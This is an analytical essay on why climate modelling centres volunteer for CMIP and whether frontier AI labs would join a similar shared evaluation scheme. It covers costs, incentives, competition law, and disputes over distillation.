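# Why climate modelling centres volunteer for CMIP, and whether frontier AI labs would join a similar scheme

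## What joining CMIP involves and what an AI counterpart would be

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), the world's climate modelling centres run the same experiments on their own models and publish the output. CMIP is part of the World Climate Research Programme and has run in phases since 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments, draws heavily on the results. Taking part is voluntary, but nearly all the major centres do. The seventh phase, CMIP7, is now under way, and in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expect more than 30 centres to contribute.

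Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also publish test results, but each lab largely picks its own tests. Whether they would volunteer for something like CMIP depends on why the climate centres volunteer, which depends on what the centres agree to do.

A global climate model is a computer program that calculates how the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice change over time. It divides the planet into a grid of cells and repeatedly applies the equations of motion and heat to each one, over simulated decades or centuries. Even a fine grid has cells about 25 km across, much larger than a cloud, so modellers represent clouds and other small processes with simplified formulas, and each team simplifies differently. The overview on CMIP's website explains that this makes comparison useful, because a result that differently built models agree on probably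 doesn't depend on one team's simplifications. "Coupled" in the project's name means that the simulated ocean and atmosphere affect each other.

The model builders are mostly national weather services, government laboratories and publicly funded institutes, such as the Met Office in Britain, the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States and the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace in France. Australia's CMIP7 model, ACCESS-ESM1.6, is typical. Scimex's *Australia's climate future* reports that it came from a joint effort across the country's national research infrastructures.

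### From AMIP to CMIP

Climate modelling once looked rather like frontier AI does now. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, a January 2025 preprint by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, including several of the project's organisers, describes how, before the first intercomparisons, a group generally analysed its own model, perhaps with close collaborators, and outsiders could not scrutinise the output. In the late 1980s, a project called FANGIO applied the same artificial change in sea temperature to 19 versions of atmospheric models. The models disagreed about how much the planet warms, mainly because they treated clouds differently, which no group could have learned from its own model alone.

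The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) followed, and the World Climate Research Programme's scientific committee endorsed it in 1990. Every group simulated the decade from 1979 to 1988 with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, solar input and carbon dioxide concentration, and submitted its output in a standard format. As an inducement, the US Department of Energy offered time on the supercomputers at its Livermore laboratory. Durack and colleagues report that 12 groups ran their models there; for many participants it was the first chance to simulate more than one year. By 1995, 31 groups had taken part, almost the whole atmospheric modelling community, according to *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020).

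AMIP's models used prescribed ocean conditions, so they could not simulate a changing climate. CMIP extended the method to coupled ocean-atmosphere models. Its first phase had a single experiment, and the second simulated carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year. Durack and colleagues give the following figures for CMIP's growth (the early data volumes are rough estimates).

| Phase | Operations began | Experiments | Data volume |
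|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1 | about 1 GB |
| AMIP2 | 1996 | 1 | about 500 GB |
| CMIP1 | 1996 | 1 | about 1 GB |
| CMIP2 and 2+ | 1999 | 2 | about 500 GB |
| CMIP3 | 2004 | 12 | 39 TB |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | 37 | 1.5 PB |
| CMIP6 | 2018 | 322 | more than 16 PB |

CMIP3 was the first phase to open its whole archive to any researcher or student. The organisers then skipped the number four so that CMIP5 would match the IPCC's fifth report. CMIP6 drew 49 modelling groups by Durack and colleagues' count, and more than 50 by CMIP's own. The organisers expect CMIP7 to be smaller, with 30-odd centres producing a little over 5 petabytes (PB) of data, where a petabyte is a million gigabytes. They made that estimate in May 2026, before the first data were due.

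### What a centre does to take part

The price of entry is a short list of standard experiments, the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the last word being German for "climate"). In CMIP6 it had four main experiments, and a centre also had to simulate the historical period. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, set out the CMIP7 version, which has eight:

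- A control run holds the conditions of 1850 constant for at least 400 simulated years, to show how far the model drifts or fluctuates with nothing pushing it.
- A historical run covers 1850 to 2021 with the changes in greenhouse gases, volcanic dust and sunlight that actually occurred.
- In one idealised run carbon dioxide quadruples overnight and the model then runs for 300 years, which gives an estimate of how much warming eventually follows.
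- In another it rises by 1% a year for 150 years, doubling after about 70.
- The old AMIP experiment survives, now covering 1979 to 2021.
- Three shorter runs of the atmosphere alone, 30 years each, measure how strongly a given change in gases disturbs the planet's energy balance in that particular model.

At these lengths the eight come to more than 1,100 simulated years, and that is after the "spin-up", the long preliminary run in which a model settles into a steady state. It sounds like a heavy toll, but Durack and colleagues say the organisers chose the CMIP6 set because groups typically run those simulations anyway while they develop a model. Most of the DECK is work a centre would have done for its own purposes. (How mandatory it is depends slightly on the document. Dunne and colleagues call the DECK mandatory; the participation guidance from CMIP speaks of "required" DECK experiments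 in one place and in another says that each model "is encouraged" to contribute them.)

Beyond the DECK, centres can choose among model intercomparison projects (MIPs), which research communities design to study particular topics such as ice sheets or monsoons. For CMIP7, the organisers have also drawn up an Assessment Fast Track, a small set of experiments that they want done early enough for the next IPCC report.

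The guidance also sets out the paperwork step by step. The centre registers its institution and its model and supplies a standard description of how the model works, without which it cannot publish. It runs the experiments with the common input data and documents any departure from them. It should save a core list of about 130 variables from every experiment, including temperature and rainfall, and more if it can. It rewrites the output so that its files have the same structure, names and units as everyone else's, a step called "CMORizing" after the software that does it. After automated quality checks, the files go onto the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of data servers open to researchers worldwide. If someone later finds a mistake, the centre logs it in a public register, withdraws the faulty data and publishes a corrected version.

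The quality checks concern the form of the data, so a model that warms implausibly fast passes them as easily as any other. The centre publishes simulation output, whereas an AI lab would normally publish a score. Anyone can then download the files and judge the model, and Durack and colleagues note that most of the analysis now happens outside the centres that produced the data.

### How voluntary it is

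Before each phase, the organisers ask the modelling groups whether they want another one. Durack and colleagues write that if the groups did not think the science worth the effort, "CMIP would end". For CMIP6, the panel in charge would approve a specialised MIP only if at least eight groups committed to its experiments. Carlson and Eyring (2016), in *Contributions to Climate Science of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, put the number at ten or more, perhaps because they were describing what the successful proposals achieved. Either way, the centres could collectively block a specialised MIP, and each could choose which of the approved ones to join.

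Centres do use that freedom. CMIP2+ was meant to collect many more variables from the runs of the early phases, which meant a good deal of extra work, and Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues record that only 12 complete sets of output came in. When the planners of CMIP7 asked centres which of the proposed experiments they would run, the five scenarios of future emissions were the only item that every responding centre intended to run (*Fast Track v1 survey analysis ANONYMISED*). One respondent dismissed the ten-year prediction experiments as unskilful and too expensive.

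Centres are formally free to decline, but they can still face a good deal of pressure. Durack and colleagues concede that groups felt obliged to run everything in CMIP5. The looser design of CMIP6 was meant to fix this, but Dunne and colleagues report that centres came to see the combined requests of its many MIPs as a single demand, and that the centres' own eagerness to get results into the IPCC report made matters worse. Dunne and colleagues also acknowledge that the modelling centres carry most of the burden, while the credit for analysis goes to whoever writes the papers. Joining is therefore voluntary in that CMIP does not penalise a centre for refusing, and a centre's reasons for accepting must come from elsewhere.

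### What frontier labs do today

When a frontier lab releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, its own report on what the model can do and what risks the lab found. The lab chooses the tests, how to run them and which results to publish. Many of the tests are benchmarks, standard sets of problems with a scoring rule, and some of these are shared across labs. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that almost all leading developers report scores on capability benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions) and SWE-bench (software faults to repair), but that reporting on benchmarks for safety, fairness and the like is sparse. According to AI News, most of those entries in the chapter's table are blank: only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 has one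 for StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Newer models have since replaced both. Readers can't tell whether a blank means that the lab never ran the test or that it ran the test and didn't publish the score.

Even when two labs publish a number for the same property, the numbers may not be comparable. Suppose that a model resists 99 out of 100 attempts to trick it into giving dangerous instructions. A lab that tests single attempts will report 99% robustness. A lab that allows the attacker 100 tries per request, and counts the model as robust only if it withstands them all, will report about 37% (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, if the attempts are independent). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluation of language models goes wrong, puts ten models on a common scale for seven indicators, using system cards, public safety reports and independent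 benchmarks, and has to estimate 13 of the 70 entries. It cautions that rescaling the figures "does not make the underlying protocols equivalent". Each lab's own figures may also be unreliable. The co-chairs of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) write that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report.

### What a counterpart to CMIP would require

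A shared evaluation protocol here means that several developers' models take the same tests under the same conditions, including the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the instructions given. All results, including those that reflect badly on the developer, are published in a common record, in one format, so that anyone can compare them.

All four features are necessary. System cards already overlap on some tests, which is a weak form of the first feature without the second. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard layer for documenting published test results, which is the third feature by itself, and warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer could present complete documentation as if it proved that the testing was good. The last feature is what makes joining a real commitment, since a lab that can withhold bad results gives up very little.

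CMIP has the first three, apart from documented departures from the common inputs. It is less strict on the fourth than its reputation suggests. A centre tunes its model before submitting anything, and the rules do not stop it from holding back a model that behaves badly. But it cannot submit only its best-looking experiments, because the DECK experiments are required as a set. An AI protocol modelled on CMIP would therefore need an agreed core of tests that a lab publishes in full or not at all, but it would not have to force labs to test every model they train.

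Two features of CMIP would be harder to carry over to AI labs. First, a climate centre runs its own model on its own machines and publishes the output, so others can check the conclusions. The nearest equivalent for a lab would be to publish its model's actual answers, which would disclose much more than a score. Second, the DECK can stay the same for decades even though everyone knows its contents. The AMIP design has lasted so well that *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) now applies it to AI models of weather and climate. Most tests of language models have right answers, and a lab that has seen the questions can train on them, so the core tests would need a secret portion or regular renewal, and someone to maintain them.

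Carlson and Eyring, writing when Carlson was director of the World Climate Research Programme, said they knew of no comparable effort in physics, medicine, economics, energy or weaponry. They meant this as praise and were hardly neutral, but if they are right, it is a reason for caution about expecting a similar scheme in another field, especially a commercial one. Four motives might explain why the centres volunteer: access to everyone else's results, reputation, a place in the evidence that the IPCC assesses, and the expectations of their funders. All four apply to institutions that are mostly publicly funded and give their output away. Frontier labs sell access to their models, often to the same customers, and a common record of results would show those customers which lab had done worse.

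## What taking part costs and who pays

A centre that joins CMIP pays for its own simulations, usually from a national research budget. Slingo, New and colleagues (2018), in *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)*, estimated national investments in CMIP6 at more than US$3 billion and called the figure conservative. Lamarque (2022), in *CMIP*, a talk by a laboratory director at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), repeats the figure and explains that it covers supercomputing and the time scientists spend developing and running the models and designing the experiments.

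That comes to about $61 million for each of the 49 groups in CMIP6. This average is a poor guide to what CMIP adds to a centre's spending, because it includes the cost of developing the models, which the centres exist to do. It is also closer to a forecast than a record of spending, because the review came out in September 2018, only four months after the first CMIP6 data. The World Meteorological Organization's *Review of the World Climate Research Programme* gives a larger figure, over US$4 billion, but that covers all the nationally funded research that the IPCC's sixth report would draw on.

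### Computing

There are measurements for the computing alone. *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science* (Acosta, Palomas and colleagues, 2024) compiles figures from 14 institutions, most of them European, on 33 model configurations that together simulated almost 500,000 years. The basic unit is the core hour, one processor core working for one hour. The French IPSL model needed 1,900 core hours for each simulated year, and the Met Office's medium-resolution model, which has a much finer grid, needed about 63,000.

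Those figures allow a rough estimate of the minimum computing needed to take part. The eight compulsory DECK experiments of CMIP7 add up to about 1,150 simulated years. A model that needs as little computing per simulated year as IPSL's would take a little over 2 million core hours to run them, before spin-up. IPSL used 320 million core hours on CMIP6 as a whole, so the compulsory experiments would have been under 1% of its total. The rest went on spin-up, discarded runs and experiments it had chosen to do.

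Finer models also take a long time to run. Each simulated year starts from the end of the one before, so a centre can't shorten a single run by simulating its years in parallel. Including queues and interruptions, the Met Office's medium-resolution model simulated 1.32 years a day. At that speed, the 400-year control run would take ten months, while IPSL's model would finish it in five weeks.

Acosta and colleagues also asked how much computing lay behind the results that proved scientifically useful, how much the institution used in all, and how much labour the runs took. Five institutions gave a figure for labour:

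| Institution | Useful simulated years | Core hours for those years | All core hours | Person-months to run the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNRM-CERFACS (France) | 47,000 | 160 million | 365 million | 450 |
| IPSL (France) | 75,000 | 150 million | 320 million | 200 |
| NorESM (Norway) | 23,096 | 27 million | 80 million | 150 |
| EC-Earth (European consortium) | 28,105 | 31 million | 46 million | 115 |
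| CMCC (Italy) | 965 | 2 million | not given | 7 |

Three of the five used more than twice as much computing as their useful results needed, because the total includes spin-up and every discarded run. The labour column is harder to interpret, since the institutions did not all measure labour the same way, but 450 person-months is more than 37 years of one person's work.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. The eight institutions that reported energy use consumed about 13 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling, which would cost about $2 million at 15 US cents a kilowatt-hour. Acosta and colleagues estimate the resulting emissions at 1,692 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about twice what an 80-person research group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center emits in a year.

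### Staff time

After the simulations, staff have to convert the output into files that match the other centres', and at some centres this has taken as long as the modelling. NCAR took about 18 months to generate its raw output for CMIP5 and another 18 months to format and publish it. *A new end-to-end workflow for the Community Earth System Model* (Mickelson, Bertini and colleagues, 2020) reports that NCAR missed several deadlines and published only about 165 terabytes of its roughly 2.5 petabytes of raw data.

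Preparing model output for CMIP is dull work. A model saves all its variables together for each moment, while a researcher usually wants one variable, such as rainfall, over many years. Staff therefore have to rearrange the files before they can standardise them. In CMIP5, different people at NCAR ran each step by hand, and the process stopped whenever the person needed for the next step was away.

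For CMIP6, NCAR committed to 130 experiments, which took more than 1,000 runs, 37,000 simulated years and 190 million processor hours. Two full-time employees spent up to three years writing new formatting software, and the 20 people who would run the experiments each had about two hours of training. With the new software, one conversion took four and a half minutes instead of five and a half hours, and Mickelson and colleagues estimate that the centre delivered six times as much data in a third of the time.

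According to Mizielinski's *Multi platform data delivery workflows for CMIP6 and beyond*, the Met Office's two formatting servers for CMIP5 each handled about 60 gigabytes a day, and the Met Office expected to submit about 1.5 petabytes to the core of CMIP6. At the old speed, formatting that much data would have taken the two servers about 34 years.

Taking part in CMIP leaves modelling centres less time for other work. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues report that CMIP5 was so demanding that it blocked other research at the centres.

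### Cost and turnout

If cost matters, more centres should take part when someone else pays, and fewer when the organisers ask more of them. Two episodes from the early years fit this, though neither is a clean test.

AMIP needed a series of expensive simulations, and its planners thought that it would not get going without access to powerful computers. Led by the atmospheric scientist W. Lawrence Gates, they persuaded the US Department of Energy to supply them. The department already had a supercomputing centre at its Livermore laboratory, so the offer probably cost it less than it was worth to the guests. Durack and colleagues write that the machines enticed the 12 groups that ran their models there. But those were fewer than half of the 31 that eventually joined, so most groups found the computing elsewhere. (Several of Durack's co-authors work at Livermore, and may be inclined to rate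 the offer highly.)

CMIP2+, with its 12 complete sets of output, is the opposite case. The groups had already run the simulations, so most of the new work must have been extracting, formatting and sending the extra variables. The collection was also not complete in time for the IPCC's third report, and a group that expected this had less reason to hurry. Still, CMIP2+ suggests that tedious work can put centres off even when the computing is already done.

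For CMIP3, the organisers set detailed rules for the output, which made the data easier to use but the centres' job harder. The Livermore programme then wrote and gave away software to do the reformatting. This reduced the burden on the centres' staff, as the free supercomputers had reduced the burden of computing, and it cost far less.

National funders now pay for nearly all the modelling. The shared parts, such as the data network and the common standards, depend on separate grants, including a European Union project to make publishing easier. In a paper for the WMO's congress, the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) called parts of CMIP fragile or unsustainable for lack of steady funding. At the time, CMIP's data system was serving 50 to 100 terabytes a day to more than 10,000 users. Each country has less reason to pay for the shared archive than for its own model.

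### What a test round would cost a lab

Running a language model through a set of tests is very cheap by comparison. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran models on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 hard mathematics problems, and capped spending at $300 a problem, or $20,400 a model. A company with revenue of $1 billion a year, much less than the largest frontier labs take in, earns that in about 11 minutes.

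A shared protocol would contain more than one test. Fifty test sets at the same price would cost about $1 million a model, or nine hours of that company's revenue. Some would cost more than the mathematics test, because a test of whether a model resists misuse may allow an attacker 100 tries at each request, and a test of long computer tasks may run for days. Even at ten times the price, all fifty would cost less than four days' revenue.

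The cap is part of the test conditions, because a model that fails a problem at $300 might solve it at $3,000. Two labs' scores are comparable only if both had the same budget, so the protocol would have to set one. A generous budget would favour models that make good use of long runs.

As in climate modelling, the main expense is building the model, which the lab has already done for its own purposes. Labs also run many tests before each release, so part of the round would replace work they already do, much as the DECK overlaps with a centre's own development runs. The remaining expense is engineers' time, which NCAR's experience suggests is high in the first round and low once the software exists. Paying two engineers for three years would be a noticeable expense for a university but a trivial one for a frontier lab, although the lab might be reluctant to take them off other work.

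### Delay and dangerous results

Delay could easily cost more than the tests. If a new model would add 10% to the same company's $1 billion annual revenue, each week of delay would cost about $1.9 million, more than 90 times the bill for the mathematics test. A rival might also launch first.

Whether the protocol causes any delay depends on when the results are due. CMIP doesn't delay anyone's model. A centre can use a new version for its own research while it prepares the files, and NCAR could finish CMIP5 late and still take part in CMIP6. An AI scheme could likewise let a lab release its model and publish the results within, say, a month. That would remove most of the burden of taking part, but the public would learn about a dangerous model only after it was in use. This is acceptable if the scheme is meant only to make models comparable. If it is meant to stop unsafe releases, the results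 have to come first, and labs that join have to accept the delay.

Publishing results also carries risks for AI labs that climate centres hardly face. Climate simulations are hard to misuse, but a model's full answers to a test on making pathogens or breaking into computers could help someone do those things. Competitors could also use the answers for distillation, the training of one AI model on another's outputs. Publishing only the score is safer, though an attacker could still use a high score to choose a model.

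A lab could reasonably refuse to publish its model's answers on dangerous subjects, so the protocol would need a separate rule for them. An outside evaluator could run the tests in a secure facility, keep the answers, and publish only whether the model crossed an agreed threshold. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, since they couldn't repeat the analysis as climate researchers can. This would make the scheme less like CMIP for the results that matter most for safety, but if full publication were required, probably no lab would join.

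### Competition law

Agreements between rivals can also breach competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrain competition, and neither has a general exemption for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work.

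A lab's antitrust risk depends on what it agrees to. The risk is lower if labs agree only to take the same tests and publish the scores, because customers get more information and each lab can still price and release its models as it likes. It is higher if they agree not to release a model until it passes, because that limits what they sell. Meetings can also create risk, since engineers who compare notes on unreleased models may disclose launch dates and capabilities, which competition authorities treat as commercially sensitive.

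Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a technical standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody is obliged to comply, and everyone has access to the standard on fair terms. An open test protocol could probably satisfy these conditions, although a core of tests that members must publish in full is slightly at odds with the condition that nobody is obliged to comply.

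In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The guidelines had included a safe harbour for collaborations whose members held no more than 20% of the market, but the leading labs together would have exceeded that share. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act still gives some protection to joint research ventures. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harms, and a venture that has notified the government is liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages.

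On balance, competition law looks like a manageable obstacle to shared testing but a serious one to a joint promise to hold models back. A scheme organised like CMIP would lower the legal risk, because a public body or an independent institute could write the protocol and sign up each lab separately. The labs would then have little need to negotiate with one another and could take part without discussing prices or launch plans. Courts could still find an agreement between them, though, even if they dealt only through a go-between.

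### What a sponsor could pay for

Free computing helped attract modelling centres to AMIP, but it would do almost nothing to attract a frontier lab. A sponsor would do better to pay for work that no single lab has a reason to do: writing new secret questions as the old ones leak, maintaining common test software, and running a secure facility for tests on dangerous subjects. These shared costs recur with every round, and the WCRP's complaint about fragile funding suggests they are the most likely to go unpaid. A government sponsor could also ask its competition authority for a written opinion on the protocol before any lab signs.

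A sponsor could not easily compensate a lab for losing a week in a race to release a model, or for sales it might lose through a poor score. The length of any delay would depend on the protocol's deadline. CMIP has no real equivalent of the lost sales, because a centre whose model does badly has no customers to lose.

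## Access to other centres' results and outside scrutiny of one's own

Access to other centres' results gives a modelling centre little reason to contribute to CMIP, because those results are on open servers. Harvey (2026), in *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling*, reports that American groups contributed about 1 petabyte of data to CMIP6 and gained access to about 15 petabytes in return. They could have downloaded almost exactly the same data without contributing anything.

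### Public goods and club goods

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep out those who don't pay. A lighthouse is the usual example, since it guides every passing ship. One person's use of a club good also leaves no less for others, but people who don't pay can be kept out. A subscription television channel, for example, can serve one more viewer at no extra cost and cut off anyone who stops paying. People will therefore pay to join a club, whereas each user of a public good has a reason to let others pay for it.

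The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested members of a large group won't contribute to a common benefit, even if all of them want it, because each gets it anyway and no single contribution makes much difference. Something else has to induce them, either compulsion or what Olson called a selective incentive, a separate benefit that only contributors receive. One of his examples was the American Medical Association. Every doctor gained from its lobbying, but only members got its help in defending malpractice suits.

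Let V be the value to a modelling centre of everyone else's data, S the value of whatever only contributors receive, and C the cost of contributing beyond what the centre would spend on its model anyway.

- If only contributors can use the archive, a centre that joins gets V + S − C and one that stays out gets nothing, so joining pays when V + S > C.
- If anyone can use the archive, a centre that joins still gets V + S − C, but one that stays out gets V. Joining pays only when S > C.

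In the open case, V doesn't affect a centre's decision to join, however large V is. A centre that cared only about its own costs and benefits would have no more reason to join if there were 1,500 petabytes of data instead of 15.

### From registered to open access

The early archives were close to club goods. Durack and colleagues describe how the Livermore laboratory put AMIP's output on a server for registered "diagnostic subprojects", teams that had proposed a particular analysis. The first phase of AMIP had 26 subprojects, and for the second a panel reviewed 38 proposals. Registration continued through CMIP2+, and Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues write that in those years only a few modelling groups had access to the data and analysed them. Teams needed a proposal to register, not a model, so outsiders could get in, but a centre that took part was much better placed than one that didn't.

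CMIP3 moved partway from registration to open access, and every later phase has been open. The CMIP6 licences require only that users credit the source. Durack and colleagues attribute the change partly to climate researchers having come to expect open data by the early 2000s. Demand was high, with users downloading 470 terabytes from CMIP3's 39-terabyte archive by 2009, about 12 times the archive's size.

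The number of contributing groups grew after the archive opened, to 26 in CMIP5 and 49 in CMIP6, which suggests that access to results wasn't what kept centres in the scheme. This isn't conclusive, because over the same years the IPCC was relying more heavily on CMIP and more countries were building models. But access stopped being a reason to contribute in the 2000s, so it can't explain why centres joined in the 2010s.

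Access might still matter in the specialised MIPs. Under the CMIP6 rule, a MIP needed commitments from eight groups. If exactly eight had signed up, any one of them could stop it by leaving, so a group that wanted the other seven sets of results had a reason to stay. With nine signed up, that reason disappears, because the MIP could go ahead without any one of them. No centre is in this position for CMIP as a whole. The four American groups together supplied about a sixteenth of the CMIP6 archive, and the rest would have existed without them.

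The other is speed, because downloading petabytes across the world is slow. Several countries therefore keep local copies, which bring the total on the CMIP6 servers to 27.5 petabytes, well above the size of the original data. Paul Durack, who sits on the panel that oversees CMIP, told Harvey that if the US Department of Energy stops hosting a copy, the country will lose a nearby source of data for its AI tools. But this benefit goes to whoever pays for the servers, and a country could host a full copy without running any simulations.

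### What only contributors get

Outside scrutiny of a centre's model is the most plausible selective incentive in CMIP, because a centre that stays out does not get it. A federal scientist who spoke to Harvey anonymously named it as what an American group would miss if it withdrew, since researchers elsewhere would no longer examine its model. The analysts do this work at their own expense. The IPCC (2007) wrote in its fourth assessment that the CMIP3 archive had let hundreds of researchers outside the modelling groups scrutinise the models, and that intercomparison had allowed "rapid identification and correction of modelling errors".

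The IPCC gave no count of the errors, and it depended on the archive it was praising. Durack and colleagues describe a specific case. After users reported errors in one centre's CMIP3 output, the model itself turned out to contain a serious bug, and the organisers withdrew all of that centre's simulations. The centre might otherwise have gone on using the faulty model for years. For CMIP6, the public register lists more than 460 problems, and the responsible groups have resolved over half of them by adding documentation or correcting the data.

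The register is a poor measure of how much outsiders contribute, though, because its operators did not let ordinary users make entries until July 2023. The centres must therefore have made many of the 460 entries themselves. Fewer than a quarter of the CMIP6 groups used the register, which suggests that some centres put little effort into this part of the exchange.

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues are much more sceptical about the scrutiny. They sorted 280 papers based on CMIP5 results, from six leading journals, by purpose, counting some papers under more than one. Of these, 125 explored future climate change, 86 compared the simulations with observations, and 98 tried to interpret the models' behaviour. None of the 98 examined the simplified formulas inside the models. Analysts treated each model as a black box, and Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues conclude that CMIP results are "almost never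 used to guide model improvement", although improving models was one of AMIP's main aims.

An outside researcher can show that a model produces too much rain in the tropics, but dozens of formulas affect the rain, and errors in two of them may cancel out. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues cite a model in which modellers can correct the overall energy balance by changing how fast ice crystals fall, which seems to have little to do with the problem. To find the cause, someone has to change the formulas one at a time and rerun the model, and only the people who built it are well placed to do that.

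Two of the three authors worked at the laboratory behind the French IPSL model, so they knew what developers do with outside analyses. But their sample leaves out papers on only one or two models, where a team diagnosing its own model would be most likely to publish, so "almost never" may be too strong. Outsiders provide a list of symptoms and occasionally discover a plain mistake, which is useful free help but not equivalent to the work of hundreds of unpaid developers.

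A centre can get some of the benefit of comparison with other models without joining CMIP. The instructions and input data for the standard experiments are public, so it could run them privately, download everyone else's output and see where its own model stands. But other groups would not include its model in their comparisons, and staying out would save it only the small effort of formatting and publishing its output, since it would already have run the simulations. For a centre that wants the comparison anyway, C is therefore much smaller than the full cost of a CMIP round.

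Contributors also have some say in the design. The working group that formally endorsed CMIP3 consisted of representatives of the contributing centres, and centres can also decline to supply what the organisers request. AMIP2 asked for a set of statistics on how weather variables change together. The modelling groups thought these statistics were too much work for the few people who used them, and the organisers dropped them from later routine requests. The CMIP6 organisers asked for 2,062 variables, and 185 of them were not supplied by any centre. But people who contribute no simulations have influence too, and an advisory board representing researchers on climate impacts and adaptation asked for 477 of the CMIP6 variables. Influence over the data standards, which Harvey counts among the American gains, came largely from the Department of Energy's work on the archive and would not automatically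 come to a centre that only ran a model.

The benefit of outside scrutiny (S) is therefore fairly modest. It is probably enough to persuade a centre that would run the standard experiments anyway to publish the results. It is a much less convincing explanation of why NCAR took on 130 experiments for CMIP6, because NCAR did not need most of them to get a second opinion on its model.

### What a lab could learn from its rivals

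A climate centre that wants to know how another centre's model responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide generally has to wait for that centre to publish. A frontier lab can buy access to a rival's released model and test it the same day. A common record of results would save the lab from running these tests, but they are cheap, and if the record were public the lab could read it without joining the scheme.

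A lab can't buy the information it would most like to have about its rivals. It can't test their unreleased models, which would show how far ahead or behind it will be in six months. Nor can it normally test their models without safeguards. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block others, so a customer who asks for help with a cyberattack mostly learns how good the safeguards are. Only the model's developer, or an evaluator it trusts, can find out what the model could do without them. Labs also keep their training data and methods secret.

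A shared evaluation protocol would reveal some of this, depending on its rules. Publishing results before release would give rivals early notice of a new model's abilities, and testing versions without safeguards would show them something they can't now find out by buying access. Test scores wouldn't reveal training details, and a rule requiring labs to describe their training would probably fail. CMIP has struggled to get such descriptions even from centres that don't compete for customers. Its documentation system for CMIP5 arrived late and was so complicated that its maintainers entered much of the information themselves after the phase was over.

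Labs can withhold results on their unsafeguarded models, so members of a scheme could in principle share them only with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a small version of this in 2025, when they tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed. Access would then be a real reason to join, as it was for AMIP, but the public would lose the open record that a shared protocol is meant to provide. As a compromise, the scheme might publish the scores and show the detailed results only to members, though exchanging details of unreleased models would bring back the competition-law problem.

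Even if the labs shared results only among themselves, they would not gain equally. The leading lab would learn the scores of models weaker than its own, while its rivals would learn exactly how much they had to catch up. In CMIP, by contrast, no American centre lost anything when a French one downloaded its simulations.

Outside scrutiny would do even less to attract a lab, because a lab that sells its model already gets it, whereas climate centres get it mainly by joining CMIP. Customers complain, academics publish tests, and enthusiasts compete to get round the safeguards, usually within hours of a release. A protocol could add expert examination of what outsiders can't reach, especially the versions without safeguards, but a lab can arrange that privately with an evaluator of its choice and keep the report to itself.

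### Why labs guard their outputs

Labs guard their models' answers largely because of distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the replies. A full worked answer is much more useful for this than a correct result alone, because the weaker model can imitate the steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that the technique is widespread and legitimate. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is over distilling another developer's model.

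Developers can sometimes improve a model with relatively few answers from another. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used a smaller OpenAI model to translate and rework them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these. Qwen was already capable, so the examples refined its existing abilities.

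The leading labs forbid this in their terms of use. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation*, OpenAI's services agreement bars customers, with some exceptions, from using its outputs to develop competing models. Mediafax reports that Anthropic has similar restrictions. Enforcing them has been difficult. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap reasoning model, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. A year later, according to the online law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its outputs.

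In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI made another accusation, alleging wide-scale distillation by Moonshot (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI traced related activity to more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Another report, based on anonymous sources, claims that both DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their latest models heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship.

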